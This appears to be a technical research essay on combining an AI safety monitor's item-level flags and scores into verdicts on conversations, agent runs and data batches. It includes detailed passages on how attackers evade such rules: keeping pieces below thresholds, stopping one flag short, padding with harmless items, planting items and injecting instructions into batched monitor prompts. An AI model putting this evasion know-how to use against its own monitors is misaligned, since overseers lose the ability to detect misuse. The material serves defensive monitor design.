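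Neighbouring items don't always share their errors, though. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests a monitor that checks whether a self-driving model's written reasoning matches the path it plans, at steps a tenth of a second apart. Requiring flags at two consecutive steps, which is an all rule on two items, raised precision from 0.58 to 0.88 and cut recall from 0.88 to 0.60. These figures imply that false alarms fell from 16 to 2 on the 67 cases where the reasoning matched the path. Independent errors would have left about four, so the false alarms did not tend to persist from one step to the next, although the sample is small.

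An operator should therefore measure a rule's false positive rate on whole harmless conversations or runs, and check it separately for groups such as chemists or German speakers. Counting repeated flags with the same cause only once can also help. Twenty flags for the word "bomb" in a history essay are one mistake, and counting them once keeps that mistake from reaching the required number of flags by itself. However, an attacker who repeats one kind of suspicious request also gets only one flag.

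### How attackers exploit a count

Every counting rule ignores scores below the item threshold, so an attacker can try to keep each piece of an attack under it. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) used a program to soften the wording of attacks while leaving their working parts intact. A language model that judged one session at a time had about half the recall on the set with these rewritten attacks as on the benchmark's other set. The experiment was small, with 54 scenarios in each set, and its monitors all came from a single model family.

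The defender can lower the item threshold and require more flags, as in the second table, so that the attacker has to make the pieces look even more ordinary. This works only while the pieces remain at least slightly more suspicious than normal traffic. Saying little about why a request failed also helps, because when an any rule blocks immediately, the attacker learns which piece was flagged and can reword it and try again.

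An attacker can evade a rule that requires $k$ flags by stopping at $k-1$. With the twenty disguised pieces, a rule of three flags catches 32% of attackers who continue regardless of flags. But an attacker who can see the flags, perhaps because each causes a refusal, can open a new conversation after the second one and never trigger the rule. In 87% of cases, one new conversation is enough because the monitor flags at most three of the twenty pieces.

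An operator that counts flags per account can also hide the count from the user. Apple's design hid from the user's device which photos had matched and how many, although Apple intended to publish the threshold. Hiding the count hampers someone who doesn't know which items look suspicious, but does little against someone who knows exactly which of their images are illegal and keeps 29 of them, one below the threshold. Varying the threshold at random would make keeping 29 riskier, but would also sometimes flag accounts on weaker evidence.

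Padding an attack with harmless items works against rules that require a share of the items to be flagged. Suppose the operator flags a unit when the monitor flags at least 10% of its items. With twenty disguised pieces, the rule requires two flags and catches 61% of attacks. If the attacker adds 180 harmless items, the rule requires twenty flags but the unit gets about four on average, so detection practically disappears. Padding also works against a majority rule, but that rule catches so little that padding hardly seems necessary. Pramod and colleagues built a milder form of padding into their benchmark by inserting a harmless request into about half of the gaps between attack steps.

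Requiring a fixed number of flags removes the attacker's advantage from padding, but it makes honest users more likely to be wrongly flagged in long conversations. If each harmless item has an independent 1% chance of being flagged, at least three flags occur in 0.1% of harmless twenty-item units and 32% of harmless 200-item units. If the operator prevents this by tightening the item threshold for longer units, padding works again, even against the any rule. Under the bell-curve assumption, an any rule held to a 1% false-alarm rate per unit catches a plainly harmful item only 15% of the time in a 200-item unit, down from 33% in a twenty-item unit.

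Counting flags within a moving window of, say, twenty items is a reasonable compromise, because harmless items elsewhere in the conversation can't hide a burst of suspicious ones. An attacker can still put padding between the pieces of an attack, though this slows the attack down. A long harmless conversation also still contains many windows, each of which could produce a false alarm.

The all rule is the easiest to defeat, because an attacker who can add to the batch or conversation only has to include one clean item. Even if the monitor flagged every other item with certainty, it would flag the whole unit only when it also wrongly flagged the clean one, which happens 1% of the time. The rule makes more sense when the items are repeated observations of the same thing, as in the self-driving example, and the person being monitored can't insert a harmless one.

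### Planting a flag in someone else's unit

An attacker may also want a rule to fire. Under the any rule, one planted item can block a whole unit, so a contributor to a shared dataset can get everyone's work rejected with a single bad record. Someone who can email a company's AI agent might stop it by sending a message the monitor is bound to flag.

The prompt-injection runs in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark suggest that, with some monitors, an outsider could halt an agent's run by planting an instruction that the agent never follows. In the runs that count as harmless, the agent read the malicious instruction, refused it and finished the user's task. Two monitors flagged at least 63% and 86% of these runs, so an outsider could have halted most of them. A monitor that had the same view of the conversation but rated only the agent's actions caught 99.7% of the runs in which the agent obeyed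 the instruction, and flagged at most 10% of those in which it refused.

Judging the agent's actions is a good defence when the agent reads the planted item. With a batch of files or training examples, there may be no action to judge, so the operator has to look at where each item came from. If the rest of the batch is usable without the bad record, removing that record and checking the same contributor's other records does less damage than rejecting the whole batch.

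Requiring several flags makes planting harder only in proportion to $k$, and sending three emails is little more work than sending one. Apple's threshold would have forced an attacker to get about 30 matching images into the victim's library. Apple also considered harmless pictures altered to produce false matches, and planned to check every match with a second, independent fingerprint and then a human reviewer before disabling the account. These checks would expose the altered pictures, but they would not clear a victim whose library contained planted images of real abuse, because the fingerprints and the reviewer would correctly confirm what the images showed. Evidence about who put them there would have to come from elsewhere, such as login records.

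## Batches of items with no order

An operator can drop the suspicious items from a batch of uploaded records and keep the rest, which isn't an option with a conversation. The same is true of bulk requests, and of a day's logs if a reviewer can look at single entries. The operator therefore has to decide both which items to remove and whether to distrust the whole batch.

Removing the harmful items is often enough, as with the single bad record in a shared dataset. The batch verdict matters more when the harmful items are too faint to identify one by one, or when the harm comes from the items in combination. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) includes fine-tuning datasets in which every example is harmless and passes content moderation, yet the model trained on them can be made to give harmful answers. Checking such a dataset item by item removes nothing, so the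 operator has to examine what the examples do together or test the trained model.

### From scores to p-values

A score of 0.9 means little until the operator knows how often harmless items score that high. An item's p-value is the probability that a harmless item would score at least as high as it did. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, estimate it from a calibration set of $n$ items known to be harmless:

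$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration items scoring at least as high}}{n + 1}.$$

If four of 999 harmless records score at least as high as a new one, its p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. An operator who flags every item with a p-value of 1% or less will flag at most 1% of harmless items on average, however bad the monitor is. (A bad monitor just won't catch much.)

The average here is over possible calibration sets, so the rate for a particular set can be higher. Even with 1,600 calibration items, Bates and colleagues find that a rate meant to be 1% can quite possibly exceed 1.5%. To be 95% confident that the false positive rate is at most $\alpha$, a developer needs at least $\log 0.05 / \log(1-\alpha)$ independent harmless cases (Gao, 2026, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*). This is 59 cases for a rate of 5%, 299 for 1%, and 5,990 for the 0.05% that the any rule needed on twenty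 items. Because the cases must be independent, twenty records from one user may count for little more than one case.

The calibration data also have to resemble the cases the monitor will be used on. When Gao tested monitors that read an agent's internal activations, thresholds meant to give a false-alarm rate of 10% gave rates of 18.7% to 20.0% on new cases.

### Which items to remove

Suppose a batch has 10,000 records, five of them harmful, and the monitor flags 1% of harmless records and 70% of harmful ones. On average, it raises about 100 false flags and 3.5 real ones. If losing about 1% of the data is acceptable, the operator can delete every flagged record. If a person has to review each flag, or each flag amounts to an accusation against somebody, 29 false flags for every real one is probably too many.

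The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed chance of a false alarm by the number of items. To keep the chance of any false flag in a batch of 10,000 items below 5%, the operator flags only p-values up to $0.05/10{,}000$, or 0.000005. This works however the items depend on one another, but it needs a lot of harmless calibration data. The smallest p-value that a calibration set of $n$ items can produce is $1/(n+1)$, so with fewer than 199,999 items the rule cannot flag anything.

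The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of flagged items that are harmless. For a batch of $m$ items and a target rate $q$, it works as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)} \le \dots \le p_{(m)}$.
2. Find the largest rank $r$ for which $p_{(r)} \le rq/m$.
3. Flag the $r$ items with the smallest p-values, or nothing if no rank qualifies.

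With ten items and a target of 10%, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on. If the smallest p-values are 0.004, 0.022 and 0.028 and the rest are above 0.3, the second is above its limit of 0.02, but the third is below its limit of 0.03, so the procedure flags all three. Bonferroni with the same 10% would flag only the first.

The next table gives each rule's average number of real and false flags on 10,000 records, again assuming that the scores of harmless and harmful items follow bell curves of the same width.

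| Rule | 5 harmful records: real, false | 500 harmful records: real, false |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold, 1% | 3.5, 100 | 350, 95 |
| Bonferroni, 5% | 0.3, 0.05 | 29, 0.05 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, 10% | 0.5, 0.2 | 270, 29 |

With 500 harmful records, Benjamini-Hochberg finds about nine times as many as Bonferroni, because every suspicious item loosens the limit for the next one. With only five, the limit barely loosens, and the method misses all of them in nearly two thirds of batches. (False flags then make up more than 10% of the total because the 10% target applies to the false share averaged over all batches, and more than half of these batches get no flags and count as zero.) When harm is this rare, the operator of a monitor of this quality has to choose between 100 false flags and missing most of the harm, whichever correction for multiple testing is used.

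P-values that share a calibration set are slightly correlated, because an odd calibration set shifts them all in the same direction. Bates and colleagues proved that Benjamini-Hochberg still keeps its guarantee if the harmless items are independent of one another, but one person's records may not be independent. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) gives the standard correction for arbitrary dependence, Benjamini-Yekutieli, which divides $q$ by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m$. For 10,000 items that sum is about 9.8, so a 10% target becomes about 1%.

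Researchers have begun to apply these procedures to AI systems, though mostly for tasks similar to harm detection. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) uses Benjamini-Hochberg to select documents that a model probably trained on. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), language models judged whether answers were correct, and the false discovery rate stayed at or below its target in all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and dataset. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) added a procedure related to Benjamini-Hochberg to methods that search for a model's behaviours. This lowered the false discovery rate to about its target, but with half of the queries going to retesting, the methods made 36% fewer true discoveries on average.

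### Whether the batch as a whole is suspect

An operator can have good evidence that a batch contains harmful items without being able to identify them. *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (Magnani, Sesia and Solari, 2023) presents a method that tests whether a batch contains any outliers and gives a lower bound on their number. On particle-collision data, the method detected outliers in batches where Benjamini-Hochberg could single out few, and it counted more of them than Benjamini-Hochberg did.

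The simplest batch tests use either the largest score or the sum of all scores. Suppose a batch has 100 items, with scores standardised so that harmless items average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If the operator accepts false alarms on 5% of harmless batches, the threshold is about 3.3 for the largest score and about 16.4 for the sum.

| Harmful items in the batch | Caught by the largest score | Caught by the sum |
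|---|---|---|
| One, shifted by 4 | 77% | 11% |
| Thirty, each shifted by 1 | 31% | 91% |

One extreme item barely changes a sum that already varies by 10 from batch to batch. Thirty mildly raised scores add 30 to the sum, but usually none of them stands out. Among the corresponding tests on p-values, the smallest p-value and the similar Simes test suit a few strong signals, while Fisher's test, which sums $-2\log p$ over the batch, suits many weak ones.

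Fisher's test needs more care than Benjamini-Hochberg because small calibration errors add up. Bates and colleagues show that when a batch is three times the size of the calibration set, a Fisher test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 20.5%, and for one calibration set in ten the rate exceeds 71.7%. If the calibration set is ten times the size of the batch, their formula gives an average rate of 5.8%, which most operators could accept.

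Between a few strong signals and many weak ones lies a range where neither test does well. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, developed a statistic for it from an idea of John Tukey's. In Tukey's story, a young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Higher criticism makes this comparison at many levels and keeps the most surprising result:

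$$\text{HC} = \max_{i \le \alpha_0 n} \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\left(i/n - p_{(i)}\right)}{\sqrt{p_{(i)}\left(1 - p_{(i)}\right)}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of items in the batch, and $\alpha_0$ sets how far down the sorted list the search goes. The fraction measures how many standard deviations the count of small p-values is above the count expected by chance. In a harmless batch of 10,000, about 100 p-values fall below 1%, with a standard deviation of about 10. A batch with 150 would score about 5 at that level, and perhaps higher at another.

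Donoho and Jin also worked out how strong the signals must be for any test to find them. Let $n^{1-\beta}$ of the $n$ items be harmful, each with a score raised by $\sqrt{2r \log n}$ standard deviations. In very large batches, detection is possible if $r$ exceeds

$$\rho^*(\beta) = \begin{cases} \beta - \tfrac12 & \text{for } \tfrac12 < \beta \le \tfrac34, \\ \left(1 - \sqrt{1-\beta}\right)^2 & \text{for } \tfrac34 < \beta < 1, \end{cases}$$

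and impossible if $r$ is below it. Higher criticism succeeds everywhere above this boundary without knowing $\beta$ or $r$ in advance. The largest score needs $r$ to exceed the second expression over the whole range, as does Benjamini-Hochberg when the operator treats any flag as a verdict on the batch.

Higher criticism therefore beats the largest score when $\beta$ is below 3/4, which in a batch of 10,000 corresponds to between about 10 and 100 harmful items. With 40 harmful items, the boundary is a shift of 1.36 standard deviations for higher criticism and 1.58 for the largest score. With fewer than 10, the largest score does just as well, and with more than 100, a plain sum begins to work. Donoho and Jin note that the number of items required close to the boundary can be enormous, so these limits are only rough guides for real batches.

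The calculation also assumes that items are independent. If false flags in a harmless batch of 10,000 come in groups of 20, perhaps because one user's files all confuse the monitor, the expected count of 100 has a standard deviation of about 45 instead of 10. A count of 145 is then unremarkable, but assuming independence would put it 4.5 standard deviations above the mean. As with the counting rules, the operator should set the alarm level using whole harmless batches. The operator should also choose the test before looking at the batch, since Magnani and colleagues show that trying several tests and keeping the most striking result produces more false alarms.

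### Many items in one monitor call

All of this assumes that an item's score depends only on the item. But operators often save money by putting many items into one prompt and asking a language model for a list of verdicts. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, tested this on 3,962 tweets with eight commercial models. Six of the models lost less than two percentage points of accuracy with up to 100 tweets per prompt, while costs fell by over 80%.

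However, accuracy can stay almost the same while many individual verdicts change. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, sorted the same 2,000 social-media comments into different random batches of 25 and had five small open models judge how harmful each comment was. Moving a comment to another batch changed 13% to 16% of the decisions, while trivial changes to the prompt changed 4% to 7%. The AUC hardly changed, because some verdicts got better while others got worse. One model, Gemma-4, flagged 49% of the comments when it read them one at a time and 31% when it read them in batches. Four larger models were more consistent, but their decisions on harm still changed in 8% to 15% of cases.

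In Xie and Alanwar's tests on the harm task and a second task, grading short answers, even the majority verdict over fifteen random batches differed from the verdict on the item alone in 8% to 18% of cases. The verdict on the item alone isn't always better, but an operator who calibrates on items judged singly and then runs the monitor on batches will get wrong p-values, and with a model like Gemma-4 would miss harm without noticing. Calibration has to use the same batch size and the same way of filling batches as the deployed monitor. Xie and Alanwar recommend judging ambiguous items one at a time and caching the shared instructions, which recovers most of the saving from batching.

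### When the attacker chooses the batch

Someone who uploads a whole batch chooses every item's neighbours. If the monitor reads the batch in one prompt, those neighbours can influence its verdict on each item. When Xie and Alanwar lowered each of the monitor's earlier verdicts by one level, between 8% and 54% of its decisions on a later item changed.

Mixing different users' items at random stops an attacker from choosing which items are judged alongside their own, but it exposes other users' items to the attacker's instructions. *Efficient but Vulnerable* (2025) shows that an instruction hidden in one user's query can alter a model's answers to all the other queries in the same prompt, and that telling the model to treat queries independently is a weak defence. Grouping items by user confines the damage to the attacker's own items, but lets the attacker choose again which items are judged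 together. Judging each item in its own call avoids both problems, and the operator can still combine the scores afterwards in whatever groups seem useful.

How items are grouped also affects the statistics. Benjamini-Hochberg loosens its limit as suspicious items accumulate, so an attacker can add harmless items that look suspicious and cause other harmless items to be flagged. Chen, Szechtman and Seri (2025) tested this in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg*, using batches of 1,000 card transactions, 100 of them fraudulent, and a target of 10% for the share of flags that are false. Altering the p-values of 20 genuine transactions raised the average false share from 9% to 31%, and the number of flags from 58 to 89. Their attacker knew which transactions were genuine and saw all the p-values. That is a lot to know, but someone trying to overwhelm the reviewers could approximate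 the attack. The damage was smaller where the real signals were strong.

An attacker can hide harmful items by padding the batch with harmless ones. Adding 90,000 harmless records to the batch with 500 harmful ones cuts the share of the harmful records that Benjamini-Hochberg catches from 54% to about 20%.

Random assignment stops an attacker from aiming decoys at a particular batch, but it also scatters the evidence of a real attack. Suppose that one user sends 1,000 of a day's million items, and 500 of them are harmful, each with its score raised by one standard deviation. If items are grouped by user, the harmful ones raise the sum of that user's scores about 16 standard deviations above normal. If items are spread at random over 100 batches of 10,000, the harmful ones raise each batch's sum by about 0.05 standard deviations, which is too little for any test to detect. Grouping by user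 is therefore much better for judging a batch as a whole, as long as the attacker keeps to one account. The attacker could still hide the attack by adding harmless items, but would need about 92,000 items in total before an alarm set at 5% false positives missed it half the time. A cap on how much one user can submit makes this harder.

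## Combining scores: maximum, average, top few and weighted sums

A counting rule treats all flags alike, but a flag from a monitor that almost never raises false alarms is stronger evidence than a flag from one that often does. Similarly, a score of 0.99 is usually stronger evidence than a score of 0.81, even if both are above the threshold. An operator can use this information by weighting the verdicts or combining the raw scores.

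### The best weights for independent verdicts

*Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* (Chair and Varshney, 1986) solved the weighting problem for surveillance sensors. In its setup, several detectors each report yes or no to a central unit, which has to make one decision. The rule has since spread to other fields. For example, *Heart Rate Variability and Respiration Signal as Diagnostic Tools* (2016) uses it to combine alarms for sepsis in newborn babies.

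Suppose that a monitor flags item $i$ with probability $t_i$ if the unit is an attack and with probability $f_i$ if the unit is harmless, and that the verdicts are independent within each of the two cases. By Bayes' rule, a flag multiplies the odds of an attack by $t_i/f_i$, and a pass multiplies them by $(1-t_i)/(1-f_i)$. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

$$\ln(\text{odds after}) = \ln(\text{odds before}) + \sum_{\text{flagged}} \ln\frac{t_i}{f_i} + \sum_{\text{passed}} \ln\frac{1-t_i}{1-f_i}.$$

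The operator acts if the total exceeds a threshold that depends on how bad a missed attack is compared with a false alarm. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is zero, which means even odds. No other rule that uses the same verdicts has a lower expected loss.

In the earlier attack with twenty disguised pieces, the monitor flags 10% of the pieces and 1% of harmless items. A flag adds $\ln 10$, or 2.30, to the total, and a pass subtracts 0.095. If the prior odds of an attack are 1 to 10,000, the total starts at −9.21. Four flags and sixteen passes bring it to −1.53, or odds of about 1 to 5. Five flags and fifteen passes bring it to 0.87, or 2.4 to 1. The operator therefore needs five flags to reach even odds, and only about 4% of these attacks produce that many. An operator who considers a missed attack 100 times as bad as a false alarm should act at odds of 1 to 100, which three flags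 are enough to reach.

Operators who can't put numbers on the prior odds and the harm from errors can instead set the threshold by deciding how many false alarms they will accept. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) describes this method, called the Neyman-Pearson rule.

In the example every flag has the same weight, so the weighted sum only determines which $k$ to use in a k-of-n rule. Viswanathan and Varshney (1997), in *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors*, give this as a general result for identical detectors. The weights matter more when items differ. Suppose a second monitor reads an agent's tool calls and flags 50% of the calls in attacks and 0.1% of harmless calls. Each call it flags adds 6.21 to the sum, the same as 2.7 flagged messages, and each call it passes subtracts 0.69, the same as seven clean messages.

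The independence assumption matters much more here than it did for counting, because the formula multiplies the odds again for every flag. If flags are independent, five in twenty turns multiply the odds by about 24,000, to 2.4 to 1. But suppose, as in the earlier example, that the false positives fall mostly on the 3% of users who are specialists, with 26% of their harmless turns flagged. A chemist would then typically get about five flags in twenty harmless turns, so five flags multiply the odds by only about 5, to roughly 1 to 1,900.

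*Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* (Kam, Zhu and Gray, 1992) extends the rule to correlated verdicts, using the correlations within every pair, triple and larger group of verdicts. Twenty verdicts have over a million of these correlations, and few operators could estimate them, especially for attacks. It is more practical to keep the simple weights, treat the total as a score rather than as odds, and set its threshold using whole harmless conversations.

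### What the weights assume about the attack

An operator can measure $f$ on harmless traffic, but $t$ depends on the attack. *Decision Fusion with Unknown Sensor Detection Probability* (Ciuonzo and Salvo Rossi, 2013) describes the same problem for sensors, whose detection rate depends on features of an event nobody has seen yet. The problem is worse with AI misuse because the attacker chooses those features.

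Suppose the operator estimated $t$ from plainly harmful messages, 70% of which the monitor flags. A flag now adds 4.25 to the total and a pass subtracts 1.19. An attack with twenty disguised pieces typically gets two flags and eighteen passes, for a total of −13, so the rule divides the estimated odds of an attack by 440,000. With the right weights, the same verdicts would multiply those odds by 18. The rule now needs seven flags instead of five to reach even odds, and the share of disguised attacks that get enough flags falls from 4.3% to 0.2%.

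The opposite mistake is to use weights for disguised pieces when the attack is one plainly harmful item among nineteen harmless ones. The harmful item could be in any position, so the correct calculation averages over the positions. With $k$ flags among $n$ items, the odds change by a factor of

$$\frac{k}{n}\cdot\frac{t}{f} + \Big(1-\frac{k}{n}\Big)\frac{1-t}{1-f}.$$

If $t$ is 70% and $f$ is 1%, one flag in twenty multiplies the odds by 3.8. Five flags multiply them by only 18, because at most one of the five can be real. With disguised pieces, the same five flags multiplied the odds by 24,000.

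An operator who doesn't know which attack to expect can calculate both factors and average them. With five flags, the average is about 12,000. It is at least half of the larger factor, so covering both attacks loses little evidence. But the average only covers attacks that somebody thought of in advance.

Ciuonzo and Salvo Rossi also compare rules that don't need $t$. The simplest counts flags. Another, designed for weak signals, uses only the false positive rates $f_i$. When the verdicts reach the decision maker without errors, as a monitor's do, this rule scores a flag as 1 and a pass as 0, subtracts $f_i$, and divides by $\sqrt{f_i(1-f_i)}$. A flag from a monitor with a false positive rate of 0.1% then counts about three times as much as a flag from one with a rate of 1%. The rule seems a sensible default when several monitors of different quality watch the same service and nobody has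 good data on attacks.

Weighted sums also give attackers something to exploit, because every pass lowers the total. With the weights for disguised pieces, about 32 harmless items cancel one flag on average. With the weights for plainly harmful items, about four do. The operator can set the weight of a pass to zero, but then long harmless conversations cause false alarms, as they do when a rule requires a fixed number of flags. (A total that the monitor updates after every turn can instead limit how much credit a user builds up.)

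The same problem arises when the weights apply to different signals. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* combines three in a fixed weighted sum: how far the conversation has drifted from its start, how much sensitive information the model has disclosed, and how quickly its refusals are declining. The sum had an AUC of 0.94 on split-up questions and nearly 1 on users who gradually wear down the model's refusals. On three other kinds of attack it did worse than chance:

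- 0.42 when the user collected facts about a person piece by piece
- 0.27 when the user first got the model to play a character
- 0.26 when long harmless turns surrounded the harmful one.

Learning the combination from data didn't remove the problem. A small neural network trained on four of the five kinds and tested on the fifth had an AUC of 0.34 on split-up questions and 0.42 on fact collecting. These conversations are synthetic, and some of the failures come from the benchmark's design. In the fact-collecting set, the harmless conversations mention famous people such as Marie Curie, which the disclosure signal wrongly counts as sensitive information. Still, a real attacker could also look for ways to exploit the weights.

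### Maximum, mean and sum of raw scores

Chair and Varshney's rule makes the best use of yes-or-no verdicts, but as *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (2026) notes, it can use only the information that the verdicts retain. If the operator still has the scores, each one can contribute its own likelihood ratio. Suppose that harmless scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that harmful scores follow the same curve shifted up by $d$. A score of $z$ then adds

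$$dz - \frac{d^2}{2}$$

to the log odds. If every item in an attack has the same shift, the best rule therefore just adds up the scores. If a single item is harmful and could be anywhere, the best rule averages $e^{dz - d^2/2}$ over the items. With $d = 2.85$, which matches a monitor that catches 70% of harmful items while flagging 1% of harmless ones, a score of 4 contributes about 1,500 to that average before dividing by $n$, and a score of 0 contributes 0.02. The highest score decides nearly everything, so taking the maximum loses very little.

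Thresholding the maximum score is equivalent to the "any" rule, because the maximum crosses the threshold exactly when at least one item's score does. An attacker can therefore beat it the same way, by keeping every item's score below the threshold.

The next table shows how four rules score some simple conversations in which harmless items always score 0.1.

| Conversation | Maximum | Mean | Mean of top three | Sum |
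|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 harmless items | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 1 item at 0.9, 19 harmless | 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 2.8 |
| 20 items at 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 8 |
| 20 items at 0.4, 180 harmless | 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.4 | 26 |
| 200 harmless items | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 20 |

Adding harmless items doesn't lower the sum, but a long harmless conversation gets a higher sum than a short attack. The mean corrects for length, which lets an attacker lower the score by adding harmless items. If the operator flags conversations with a mean above 0.2, an attacker with twenty items at 0.4 needs 41 harmless ones to get below it, and an attacker with one item at 0.9 needs eight. The maximum and the top-three mean seem unaffected by length only because every harmless item in the table scores exactly 0.1. Real harmless scores vary, so a longer conversation is more likely to contain a high one.

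Averages also have a ceiling. Let the weights $w_i$ be non-negative and add up to 1, and let $M$ be the highest score. Then

$$\sum_i w_i s_i \le \sum_i w_i M = M.$$

If every item scores below a threshold, any weighted average of the scores does too, regardless of the weights or the length of the conversation. In *Peak + Accumulation*, Corll (2026) tried an average that gave later turns up to twice the weight of the first, with a threshold of 0.7. Five of the nine handwritten attacks had a suspicious phrase in every user turn but scored only 0.3 to 0.5.

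Corll's conclusion that weighted averages are fundamentally unsuitable for conversations goes too far. The ceiling rules out averages only if the operator compares them with the threshold for single items. Averages of harmless conversations vary much less than single scores do, so they can have a lower threshold. For twenty independent items with a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 0.52 flags 1% of harmless conversations and catches 98% of conversations in which every score is up by one standard deviation. But with a single fixed threshold, twenty mildly suspicious turns get the same verdict as one, because the averages are the same, even though twenty are stronger evidence.

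### Adding persistence to the peak

Corll's alternative starts from the highest score and adds to it when suspicious turns keep coming. It is for filters that sit between an application and a model and have to decide in microseconds, without asking a language model. The filter compares each user message with lists of phrases in several categories. Trying to give the model a new role scores 0.5, for example, and claiming that somebody in authority has approved the request scores 0.3. A message that matches several categories gets the sum of their scores, up to 1. The score of the conversation is

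$$\min\Big(1,\ \max_i s_i + 0.45\,\frac{m}{n} + 0.15\,\max(0, c-1) + b\Big),$$

where $m$ of the $n$ user turns match at least one category and $c$ is the number of different categories matched. The bonus $b$ includes 0.2 if the scores rise over at least the last three turns and 0.7 if the user keeps sending nearly the same message. The filter blocks a request when the score reaches 0.7.

In one of Corll's examples, four turns score 0, 0.3, 0 and 0.5, and the two matches belong to different categories. The filter starts with the peak score of 0.5, then adds 0.225 because half of the turns match and 0.15 for the one extra category. The total is $0.5 + 0.225 + 0.15 = 0.875$, so the filter blocks the request. The weighted average would have been 0.23. Four turns that all score 0.5 in one category would total 0.95.

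Corll tested the formula on 10,654 conversations, 588 of them attacks. It caught 90.8% of the attacks and flagged 1.20% of the harmless conversations, most of which were real chats with ChatGPT. The false positives came from role-play, creative writing and discussions of what AI can do.

The recall figure is less informative than it looks. Corll built 579 of the attacks by taking suspicious sentences from a collection of jailbreak prompts, sorting them into the filter's own categories and stringing them together. Real attackers have no reason to keep to phrases that the filter knows. Corll also labelled 60 conversations as harmless although each contained one injected turn, and counted the filter as correct for letting them all through. If those were counted as attacks, recall would be 82.4%. Under the formula, one turn that scores 0.5 can never on its own block a conversation of more than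 two user turns, so catching a single plainly harmful message requires an additional rule.

The weights also fit the test set suspiciously well. When Corll raised the persistence factor from 0.375 to 0.400, recall rose from 77.4% to 89.8%. A conversation in which every turn matches one category worth 0.3 scores 0.3 plus the persistence factor, so at 0.400 it exactly reaches the 0.7 threshold. The test set contained many such conversations, and this change caught them all. Real attacks would be less uniform, so a small change in the factor would probably matter less. Corll reports choosing the factor on separate validation data, but the chart of that search shows the same numbers of attacks and harmless conversations as the final test, so it is unclear how separate the data were.

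Recall was 0% on two other datasets, one of gradual attacks in innocuous language and the other of social engineering. Corll left them out of the main results because phrase lists can't detect such attacks. That is a fair description of the filter's scope, but leaving them out means the 90.8% figure doesn't measure performance against attackers who avoid suspicious wording.

The formula doesn't fully escape dilution either, because $m/n$ is an average. Most of the attacks it missed were conversations in categories that score 0.3, with too many clean turns. At least 89% of the turns in such a conversation have to match for it to be flagged, so one clean turn in four is enough for the attack to get through. An attacker whose turns score 0.5 needs more padding. Eight suspicious turns and twelve harmless ones score $0.5 + 0.45 \times 0.4 = 0.68$, just below the threshold, as long as the attacker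 sticks to one category and avoids the bonuses.

### Which rule does best in tests

Both the mean and the maximum can fail badly on long inputs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The combined scores were for individual tokens, and some of the harmful requests were in prompts with up to a million tokens of ordinary code. The operating threshold came from short prompts.

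| How the probe combines token scores | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Maximum, two versions | 0%, 0% | 44%, 82% |
| Highest average over ten neighbouring tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Averaging diluted the request's score with the scores of the surrounding text, while taking the maximum gave long prompts far more chances of a high score than short ones. Averaging over short stretches and taking the highest average avoided both problems, since one odd token isn't enough to raise an alarm and distant text can't dilute a suspicious passage. The probes also differed in other ways, so the combining rule may not explain the whole gap. The same method could work for turns or agent steps, though it would be weaker against an attacker who spreads the pieces of a request far apart.

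Other studies that combine scores across tokens disagree about the best rule. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), which looks for invented facts in long answers, the maximum came first in all six tests. On one model, its lead over the mean grew from 8.1 to 12.1 AUC points as the length limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens. The maximum also did best in *DataShield* (2026), which masks risky passages in fine-tuning data, where the mean could dilute short risky passages and the sum could favour long ones. But on texts of at most 512 tokens, *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) got an AUC of 0.95 from the last token alone, against 0.88 for the maximum and 0.85 for the mean. A model's state at the last token can summarise what came before, which a user's last message rarely does.

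Naagarajan and Streif (2026) make the closest comparison for agents in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*. They looked for runs in which an agent quietly failed at its task, by giving up or returning a wrong answer. They scored each step by the distance between the agent's internal activations and those typical of successful runs. Of the four ways they tried of combining the step scores, the maximum was best or tied for best on only three of 13 datasets. The table gives the AUC on four datasets, each with a different best method.

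| Dataset | Maximum | Mean | Mean of top three | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service, Llama-8B | **0.810** | 0.651 | 0.725 | 0.596 |
| Financial questions, Llama-8B | 0.726 | **0.766** | 0.765 | 0.758 |
| School mathematics, Qwen-32B | 0.809 | 0.840 | **0.853** | 0.656 |
| School mathematics, Mistral-24B | 0.631 | 0.657 | 0.655 | **0.669** |

Naagarajan and Streif attribute this to where the signs of failure appear. A wrong calculation slightly disturbs several steps, which favours pooling their scores, whereas a customer-service agent that gives up does so in one conspicuous step. The top-three mean beat the maximum by a statistically significant margin on three datasets. Most of the other differences were small, and several datasets had few successful runs to compare with.

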